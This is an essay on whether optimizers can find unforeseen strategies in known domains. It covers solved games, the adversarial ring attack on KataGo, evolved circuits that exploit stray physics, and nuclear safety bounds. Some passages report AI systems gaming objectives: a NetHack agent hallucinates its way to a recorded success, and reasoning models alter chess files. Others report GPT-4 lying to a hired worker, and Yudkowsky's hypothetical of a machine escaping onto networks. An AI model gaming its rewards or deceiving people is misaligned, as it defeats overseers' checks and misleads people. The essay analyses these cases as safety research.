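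Nine Men's Morris, an old game in which players form rows of three pieces, is a sharper example. Ralph Gasser had solved it by the 1990s, and perfect play is a draw. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that holds the draw and steers towards the draws that are hardest for its opponent to hold. Once the program reaches a certain kind of position, an opponent who isn't using the solution almost always makes a mistake and loses, even though the solution has been public for years.

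The proof does give the checkers player a bound. Anyone who trusts it knows, without understanding a single line of play, that no opponent will ever beat the checkers program. So checkers is now narrow for a person who wants to know whether anyone can beat the program, but it remains rich if the same person wants to know whether anyone can beat them.

The number of positions in a game doesn't determine whether a person can hold its solution in mind. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) puts the search space and decision difficulty of a form of chess on a 5-by-5 board at about the same order of magnitude as those of checkers. Yet the paper's proof that the game is a draw is short enough for a person to check completely, partly because quick promotions allow quick checkmates, which cut off many lines of play.

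In Nim, an extreme case, two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) are an example. The same test works for heaps of a million objects. Nim stays regular however large the heaps are, so it is narrow for anyone who knows this test, but it would baffle someone who had to search it move by move.

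### Too large to search but bounded by its rules

Chess meets only one of Yudkowsky's two criteria for richness. It has too many positions to search exhaustively, but its rules make it easy to set absolute bounds on much of what can happen. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one, and no player, however skilled, can checkmate a lone king with only a king and a knight.

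A chess game also has a maximum length. Under the current tournament rules, a game is drawn if each side makes 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. The sixteen pawns can make at most six moves each, 96 in total, and there can be at most 30 captures because the kings stay on the board. Captures and pawn moves can therefore restart the count at most 126 times, so a game cannot last longer than 127 × 75 = 9,525 moves by each side. This bound follows from the rules alone, so it holds even if a superintelligence is playing.

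Chess is rich when the question is which of two given players will win, because the game is too large to search and no known rule bounds the answer, but it is narrow when the question is whether a game can last 10,000 moves. A novice who bets ten pounds on a game can't foresee how he will lose or how to avoid it, but he knows that he can't lose more than ten pounds.

Even in positions that the tables now cover, the best players used to miss results that followed from the rules. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Kasparov, playing Black, had only one move that would hold the draw, a bishop retreat to the corner. He played another move and lost. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years for anyone to establish convincingly that the retreat was the only drawing move, although this was already true in 1984.

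### The strategies that KataGo missed

Until a game is solved, the best evidence of how well a program plays is its record. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people and other strong programs, from perfect play, which picks an optimal move in every legal position. A program can be superhuman and still far from perfect, as became clear in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones, capture groups they completely surround, and compete for territory.

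KataGo has been one of the strongest Go programs since 2019. It learned by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and to estimate who is winning. Each step of this exploration is called a visit, and with 64 visits per move KataGo is already superhuman.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary had no special powers during a game, but in training it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves when looking ahead. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not see inside it. Because the adversary started from random play, they trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo before the later ones.

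The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. It got the program to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that forbade such passes, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they trained another adversary against the repaired version.

The new adversary instead gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it far stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games, though with so few games the true rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detected the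 danger only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily. It resembles Yudkowsky's AI that is less competent overall but searches a part of the space that others neglect. People can also understand its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The attack was uncontainable for KataGo's users but not strongly uncontainable, since they could see why it worked once someone had shown them.

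KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against a version of KataGo that had this defence and used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo then learned to resist them. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods, which some people had blamed for the weakness.

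| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series, trained for longer | 65,536 | 42% |
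| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The program had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves.

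Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring, and a human defender handles them all about equally well. Wu made the same point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. The defended programs had learned to handle the rings they had seen, but not rings in general.

The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more search by the defender nearly always helped. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. The attacker succeeded because it could adapt after the defence was fixed. The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program.

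*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a later network combining both types of structure evaluates ring positions somewhat more accurately. The test used 24 recorded games by the original adversary, so it measured resistance to an existing attack. Wu's defence had also done well on that kind of test.

Despite these failures, Go programs remain stronger than people in ordinary play. When Shin Jinseo, the strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, he received a two-stone handicap and extra time because, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete on even terms.

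Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because its "attack surface is narrow", meaning that an attacker can only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass. Having few possible actions is different from having few effective strategies. An observer could list every possible action on one page, but for three years neither KataGo's developer nor the many players who used the program knew about the ring. Anyone who certified KataGo because its opponents have few possible actions would have overlooked this difference.

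The ring attack depends on KataGo as well as the rules of Go, and it fails against an amateur, so it may reveal a flaw in KataGo rather than anything about Go. But the rules and KataGo together are also a formal system, as fixed as the rules while the network stays frozen. Any exact copy of KataGo loses to the same attack, whoever is watching, as we would expect if the strategy's richness is intrinsic to that system, although the surprise depended on what KataGo's users knew.

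### More truths about the same structure

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain how a game with known rules can still surprise us. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the fact that we can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but can predict that it will beat us. They ask how we can be surer of the result than of the moves that produce it, when we know all the rules.

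They answer that the rules determine a vast logical structure of possible games, and that no player, including Stockfish, has worked out all of it. A stronger player knows more truths about this structure than a weaker one. A surprising move from a stronger player is evidence of a truth we had missed, so it changes our expectations about the result even before we understand the move.

The best argument for intrinsic richness still holds on this account. The structure is the same for every player, and Kasparov's drawing move was part of it before anyone could prove it. But the structure is surprising because of the difference between what two players know about it. The account therefore fits the relational position best, where the structure is the world, Stockfish is the optimizer and we are the observer.

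By any reasonable count, KataGo has learned far more about Go than the adversary has, but the adversary wins because of one thing KataGo has not learned. KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the order of strength is circular. Predicting the winner from general ability would have been wrong in 97% of the adversary's games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Yudkowsky and Soares's rule for predicting the winner therefore holds only if the opponent has not found a gap in the stronger player's knowledge, though they are surely right about a person playing Stockfish.

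### Consequences that nobody can reach by a shortcut

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposes a different limit on what we can learn from known rules. He thinks most systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carry out computations as sophisticated as any that we, or an AI, could perform. The only way to find out what such a system will do is then to run it step by step. He calls this computational irreducibility.

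Wolfram adds that every irreducible system also contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, aspects we can predict with little effort, and that science works within these pockets. To test whether AI can find them, he trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern well but the complicated parts only roughly, and small errors spoiled everything after them.

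His general principle is a conjecture, and it doesn't identify which questions are irreducible. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved something similar about chess in 1981. When the game is extended to an *n* by *n* board, any method that always finds the winner needs time that grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary 8 by 8 board, for which a large enough table could store every answer. The solved games also had more shortcuts than their size suggested. Nim reduces to a rule about columns of digits, and Takizawa could ignore nearly all of Othello's positions.

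Where irreducibility holds, it supports the intrinsic view, because the minimum work needed to answer a question depends on the question, and greater intelligence doesn't reduce it. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account alone, by contrast, a sufficiently strong player might come to see chess as we see tic-tac-toe. Pockets of reducibility make richness depend partly on the observer, because one person may know a shortcut that another hasn't found.

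The ring attack looks like such a pocket. The adversary found it by playing a great many games, and nobody had deduced it from the rules of Go. Once it was found, an expert could learn it from a few game records and describe it in a sentence. Irreducibility would prevent anyone, including an attacker, from foreseeing everything that can happen on the board, but one overlooked pocket was enough to beat KataGo.

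## Circuits and games that used physical effects their designers left out

The manual for a computer chip resembles the rules of a formal game, because it lists every setting of the chip and the logical function each one produces. The manual describes an ideal chip, but in the 1990s a few researchers ran evolutionary algorithms on real ones.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes the first circuit that an algorithm evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a user can rewire by loading bits into its memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the 4,096 cells on a Xilinx XC6216 chip. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours. Setting all hundred cells took 1,800 bits.

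The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would have been trivial with a clock or a few outside components, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task impossible. A cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. If a cell took a full second, the circuit would have had to tell an interval of more than two days from one of about five and a half hours, using only the cells to measure time.

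The algorithm began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm bred the other 49 from parents with mostly high scores, changing two or three bits in each on average. No circuit in the first generation showed any ability to tell the tones apart, but by about generation 4,100 Thompson could see no fault on an oscilloscope. The run ended after 5,000 generations and two to three weeks. By then the algorithm had tried at most 250,000 of about 7 × 10⁵⁴¹ possible settings.

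Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. His program held cells at a constant value one at a time, keeping each change if the circuit performed as well as before. This left 32 cells. Some had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant, in one case much worse. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

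When Thompson and Paul Layzell later probed the circuit, they found that all activity in it stopped while the input was high, but it still gave the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. Something in the chip kept track of the pulse's length, and their best guess was that a tiny unintended capacitance slowly charged or discharged. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a version they built from separate chips worked. An engineer who saw the 1,800 bits beforehand would presumably have rejected them. In this respect the circuit resembles the sketch of an air conditioner in the 11th century, except that anyone with an oscilloscope could confirm at once that the circuit worked.

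The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the whole ten-degree range that occurred during evolution and got worse only gradually outside it. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker to the wrong voltage for one of the tones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes the circuit as working only in the temperature conditions of the lab, which is a little too strong. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

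Later experiments found similar effects on other hardware. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Evolving hardware by direct bitstream manipulation of a modern FPGA*, evolved a tone discriminator on a Lattice iCE40 chip. *Evolution in Materio* reports another in a liquid crystal display, and the researchers assume it relied on capacitance inside the display. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on an iCE40 and loaded the same bits onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. The oscillator's frequency varied by up to 100 cycles per second even on its original chip, so it may be an unusually fragile case.

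A machine that accepts only ten button presses is narrow partly because an observer can try every sequence on a copy. These experiments show that this works only if the copy matches the original in every respect that affects the result. Two chips with the same model number may differ in one of those respects.

### The digital abstraction

Engineers normally keep such physical effects out of their designs by using the digital abstraction, the practice of treating each voltage in a circuit as either 0 or 1. A logic gate is a few transistors that amplify their input so strongly that the output soon reaches its highest or lowest voltage and stays there. If interference lowers a 5-volt signal to 4.6 volts, the next gate still responds as it would to 5 volts and puts out a full-strength signal, so the disturbance goes no further. An engineer can then ignore voltages and describe a two-input gate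 by its output for each of the four input combinations.

The abstraction holds only if each gate has time to settle, so designers let a gate's output feed back to its own input only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock. According to Thompson, designing his evolved circuit on paper would require equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Designers avoid this by dividing a system into parts, limiting how the parts can affect one another, and repeating the process at larger scales.

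Digital designers in effect make the chip narrow by agreeing not to use most of what it can do. Their model of the chip is short, like the butcher's description of a brain, and it is accurate as long as every designer keeps to the agreement, but nothing in the silicon enforces it. Thompson scored circuits only on their output voltage, so a circuit full of free-running loops lost no points for breaking the designers' rule. He writes that the waveforms halfway through the run "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

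The chip's wiring did restrict the algorithm. Every internal connection carries signals in only one direction, so no setting can join two outputs and damage the device. This let Thompson load random bits without checking them first. The restriction applied to every search on that chip, unlike the rule about loops, which people could choose to ignore.

### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

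*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a stranger result from a similar experiment. Layzell had built a board on which programmable switches could connect ten transistors in any combination. An algorithm set the switches, searching for a circuit that oscillated 25,000 times per second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to time an oscillator, but Layzell supplied none. Because a random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, he also gave points for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, to give the search a starting point.

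Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating properly, and an oscilloscope showed their frequency fluctuating rapidly. These circuits were radio receivers that used the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby PCs. The signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

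Layzell had taken precautions against false successes. His measuring equipment prevented aliasing, an error in which a fast signal, sampled at intervals, looks like a slower one. (The circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reached their target through aliasing, by oscillating at a multiple of it.) He had also foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from its surroundings. The source he thought of was the 50-cycle hum of the British mains, so he gave no credit for frequencies up to 60 cycles per second.

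Other circuits on the board depended on equipment elsewhere in the laboratory. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Others oscillated until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though Layzell had filtered the power supply. Bird and Layzell conclude that such a search may exploit any physical property of the circuit's surroundings that can influence it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI systems, arguing that once an optimizer is exposed to the real world, anything that can influence its objective can become part of its environment.

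The algorithm could only set the switches, and Layzell knew what all the switches were. But the settings had effects in a domain that included the PCs and the soldering iron, while his model of that domain included little beyond the board. The radio signals were in the room whether or not anybody thought of them, as the intrinsic view of richness would predict. Layzell had the relevant knowledge, since engineers know that a wire can act as an aerial, but he had no reason to think of it while designing a test for oscillators.

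Both algorithms were far less intelligent than the people running them. They had no theory of electronics and kept whatever scored better. Their lack of theory helped, because engineers who want an oscillator start from designs they can analyse and never try the rest. A domain may therefore look narrow after very capable engineers, or a very capable AI trained on their methods, have searched it, and still offer unforeseen options to a cruder search that starts somewhere else.

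### A legal move that crashed the opponents

A program depends on a physical computer, even if the game it plays is purely mathematical. In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes one entry, an evolved neural network, that won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Storing a board a million squares wide and a million high, at one byte per square, takes a terabyte of memory, far more than a student's computer had in 1997.

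The move was legal but would have been nearly worthless on a mathematical board, so someone who had studied only the formal game could have listed it and then dismissed it. As with KataGo, the weakness was in the opponents, and a program that stored only the occupied squares would have kept running.

A more capable search can uncover such options too. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, with rewards based on a language model's judgments of progress. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, which surprised the researchers. They found that the agent stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which caused hallucinations that made every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. When a monster next to the agent happened to look like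 the Oracle, the software recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored the game more deeply.

A designer can also leave out physics that would have made an option impossible. In another case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, physicists working with William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but ended the collaboration when the new results violated another physical law. An observer who studies only a simulation may therefore worry about strategies that cannot work in reality and miss some that can, like the radio.

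### Ways to win a real game of chess

Yudkowsky generalizes from cases like these and proposes that almost all real-world domains are rich, or could be for all we know, because most things in the world are entangled with many other things. His example is a game of chess between real players. Someone who wants to win could choose moves especially likely to fool this particular opponent, but could also annoy him, bribe him with candy, drug him or shoot him. The player could also switch pieces while the opponent isn't looking, pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A sufficiently clever machine might force badly designed circuits to work as a radio, break onto a nearby wireless network and build a smarter agent on the internet. Yudkowsky leaves the list open-ended by including, as the last option, any entirely different way to get whatever winning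 was supposed to achieve.

The limits that follow from the rules of chess, such as the game's maximum length, don't apply to what a player can do outside those rules. Yudkowsky therefore ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as a richer domain than the formal game of Go. In 2025, researchers found that some reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering, altered the files of a chess game instead of playing it.

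A real domain also includes people. Dharna and colleagues retell a safety test in which the language model GPT-4 needed someone to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the hired worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had suggested hiring a worker and passed on the messages, but the model generated the lie without their suggesting it.

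Since "almost all" is vague, Yudkowsky restates his claim as a probability. He says there is at least a one-in-three chance, from our point of view, that any given superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a machine that can only report whether statements have proofs in standard set theory. He chose this threshold to make the claim definite and did not derive it from a count of cases. Because the probability describes our uncertainty, it fits the relational view of richness better than the intrinsic one. Anyone who accepts it can give a list of such an agent's strategies at most a two-in-three chance of being complete. An absolute bound, such as one from physical law, could still hold.

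The circuits are good evidence for the entanglement that Yudkowsky describes, since nobody would have guessed that a soldering iron mattered. They are weaker evidence for "almost all", because collections of anecdotes include the surprises and leave out the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Half of Layzell's runs produced the oscillators he wanted. The effects were also limited, since a circuit that can receive a stray signal can do much less than one that can join a network. An agent with a limited set of actions cannot do many of the things on Yudkowsky's list unless it can get a person or another machine to act for it. For example, a chess program that can only output moves cannot hand anyone candy.

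### Whether anyone could list the uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman goes further than Yudkowsky in thinking that nobody could complete such a list even in principle. In *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*, Kauffman (2014) returns to the screwdriver argument of *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, with examples such as opening a can of paint. He now calls the number of unordered uses of a screwdriver infinite instead of indefinite, and concludes that no algorithm can list them all or, in general, find a new one.

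Kauffman and others who take this view apply the argument to evolution. A physicist first specifies every state a system could be in, then uses laws to work out how it moves between them. According to *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), a biologist cannot specify every state, because evolution keeps changing which features matter. Bird and Layzell give the example of a bone that was once part of the gills in fish, later propped up the jaw, and now carries sound in the mammalian ear. They think new senses arise in a similar way, and that no experimenter could list all the useful signals beforehand. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) makes the stronger claim that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce how the biosphere will evolve.

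A physicist can reply that a system confined to a limited region with limited energy has only finitely many distinguishable states, which physicists generally accept. A switch with two states has 2³ = 8 possible histories over three steps. If we treat a use of the switch as any set of those histories, there are at most 2⁸ = 256 uses. The corresponding number for a screwdriver, a person and a room over one afternoon would be extremely large but still finite. Anyone can put a finite set into some order, whether or not the order is natural. The settings of Thompson's chip have an obvious order, since each is a binary number.

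Kauffman's conclusion would not follow even if there were infinitely many uses. A computer can print every possible string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest, so it will eventually print every use that someone can describe in English. But almost everything it prints will be gibberish or will describe something that doesn't work, and we have no general procedure for picking out the uses that work.

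This difficulty is the part of Kauffman's argument that still holds. A complete list of physical states would give the position of every atom without identifying which states count as opening a can of paint, and *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) insists that an account of life must include functions as well as physics. Succi (2022), in *The world beyond physics*, a critical response to Kauffman, accepts that living structures are among the states that Newtonian physics describes, though they make up an astronomically small fraction of them. *Biocosmology* (2022) counts biological possibilities as arrangements of parts such as the base pairs of DNA, but denies that we can write deterministic laws for how biological complexity develops. So we may be able to count the options in a domain without knowing which of them will matter.

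In a safety assessment, the problem of functions is smaller if somebody has already named the outcome to prevent. If that outcome is an intruder opening a particular file, each possible history either includes it or doesn't, whatever the intruder's purpose. The problem returns when nobody has considered that kind of harm, as with BSE before it appeared. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024), which builds on Kauffman's work, defines what is possible for a given individual at a given time, so two assessors of the same network could start with different lists of outcomes to check.

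Knowing that the number of possible configurations is finite also helps little in practice. Testing every configuration of Thompson's hundred cells for five seconds each would take about 10⁵²⁵ times the age of the universe, and the results would apply only to one corner of one chip within a limited range of temperatures.

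## Two nuclear weapons calculations, one right and one wrong

Nobody could test every setting of Thompson's chip, but a physicist knows without testing any that none will run for long without power. A physical law sets an absolute bound when it covers every route to an outcome and its premises are true. It can be hard to tell whether an argument meets those conditions, and nuclear weapons designers have been both right and wrong about it. In 1946 they correctly explained why a bomb could not set the air on fire, but in 1954 they predicted roughly half the energy that a test explosion released.

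### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might spread until it burned the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that such a chain reaction was very improbable, and that J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to consult the physicist Arthur Compton. The two concluded that they needed more experiments. When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

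Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument a year later in a secret report known as LA-602. Like a fire, the reaction can spread only if each new region of air gains heat faster than it loses it. The air gains heat when pairs of nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion and react. In the most energetic reaction, the pair forms a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), millions of times as much as a molecule releases in a chemical reaction. The air loses heat because electrons give off X-rays when they pass close to nuclei, and these X-rays escape through the air, which is transparent to them.

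For each nitrogen nucleus, the reaction can sustain itself only if

½ *n*⟨*σv*⟩*Q* > *R*

*n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit volume, *σ* is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, *v* is their relative speed, and *Q* is the energy from one reaction. The angle brackets stand for an average over all the speeds in the hot air, and the ½ avoids counting each collision twice. *R* is the rate at which radiation carries energy away.

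To rule out ignition, the three physicists only needed values for the left-hand side that were certainly not too low, so their policy was to make the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. They made *σ* as large as the nuclei, as if every collision caused a reaction, and assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, although some release less.

Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the "safety factor", shrinks as the air gets hotter and falls to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. That margin is thin, but no bomb of the time could heat enough air to that temperature. The bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the report's abstract, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In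 a region of hot air that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and remove still more of their energy.

The argument covers every bomb at once, because the air would lose energy faster than nitrogen could supply it whatever the bomb's shape, fuel or trigger. But the physicists still had to list the reactions in air that mattered. They set oxygen aside because its nuclei are more stable than nitrogen's, and they checked the hydrogen in clouds of steam that an explosion might raise from the sea.

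They also left out a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Nuclear tests produced so much of it that its share of atmospheric carbon doubled in the 1960s. The omission didn't change the conclusion, because this reaction releases less than a twentieth of the energy that the report had assumed for nitrogen fusion, and it uses up the neutron that starts it. The report's other estimates were also deliberately high, so its bound still held.

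Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but left open a "distant" chance that "some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself". They wanted further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere disastrously.

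The further work supported them. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often such nuclei fuse, without telling the experimenters why. Fusion turned out to be less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, then worked out what any atmosphere or ocean would need to sustain a nuclear detonation, and concluded that the Earth's cannot do so "under any circumstances". By their figures, an ocean could burn if it held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the Earth's does, and if a 20-million-megaton bomb were set off in it. The largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, released 50 megatons.

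The air was no more flammable in 1942 than in 1979, so the limit is a fact about the world, as the intrinsic view of richness implies. But the limit became easier to establish. Yudkowsky's definition depends on whether we can easily place bounds from known mechanics, so the atmosphere was still rich for Oppenheimer on his train and became narrower with respect to this one outcome as physicists learned more.

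### The yield of Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Radioactive fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

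The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium, and about 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. A neutron that hits lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium. The rest of the lithium was lithium-7, which a fast neutron can also split, producing tritium and a slower neutron that can split lithium-6. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the miscalculation to the fuel's unexpectedly large contribution. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of physicists who understood the theory but built too narrow a model from it.

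The explanation is plausible, and the dates seem to support it. A paper published on the day of the test put the tritium-producing reaction in lithium-7 at about a seventh of its modern value, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate more than six times as high, close to the modern value.

But the lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that Los Alamos simulated the explosion again with modern software and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Surprised, Los Alamos asked the rival weapons laboratory at Livermore to check, and Livermore's software gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick agree that the designers of the early 1950s handled lithium-7 crudely, but deny that this could have made the predicted yield wrong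 by a factor of two. They suspect the error came from other parts of the calculation, perhaps the equations for how materials respond to extreme heat and pressure. They also think we may never fully understand the discrepancy, which few documents from the period discuss.

Simulations can be wrong too, and two laboratories that draw on much the same nuclear data may make the same mistake. Still, modern software that includes the reaction is better evidence than a story repeated for decades. The simulations also make Bravo a more troubling example. If the designers had merely left out one reaction, a more careful list would have prevented the error. But two laboratories with every reaction on their lists, seventy years of further physics to draw on and the measured result to compare against still can't say for certain which part of the prediction failed.

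A best estimate of a bomb's yield depends on every part of the model being about right, while an upper limit can tolerate errors if their total stays within the allowance made for them. The designers of Bravo had both. According to *Castle Bravo*, a history of the test's fallout by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), the scientists running the test asked Los Alamos for the maximum possible yield as well as the most probable one. Eleven days before the explosion, Los Alamos replied with an upper limit of about 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on his own, still higher limit. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

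The limit on the yield therefore held, if only just, but about 665 islanders still received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the unexpected yield made the fallout worse but did not cause it. A later test in the same series released only 7 megatons, yet its cloud rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide within ten minutes, much like Bravo's. All the tests at Bikini that spring left measurable contamination on Rongelap, one of the inhabited atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and for a US defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the planners, but here they blame the planners' view of fallout.

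The planners had discussed Rongelap at a briefing the night before the test. They considered a pessimistic case in which low-altitude winds blew towards the atoll, and judged it safe because debris would need 12 to 15 hours to get there. The fallout came instead from the highest part of the cloud, which passed to the north. The planners had considered the threat, but their model of it led them to dismiss it. Knowing the maximum energy a bomb can release does not establish where its debris will land.

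### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Both calculations raise the question of how far anyone should trust a bound. Ord and colleagues start from the observation that a risk assessment never gives the probability of a disaster outright. It gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster, *A* means that the argument is sound and ¬*A* means that it is flawed, then

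*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) *P*(¬*A*)

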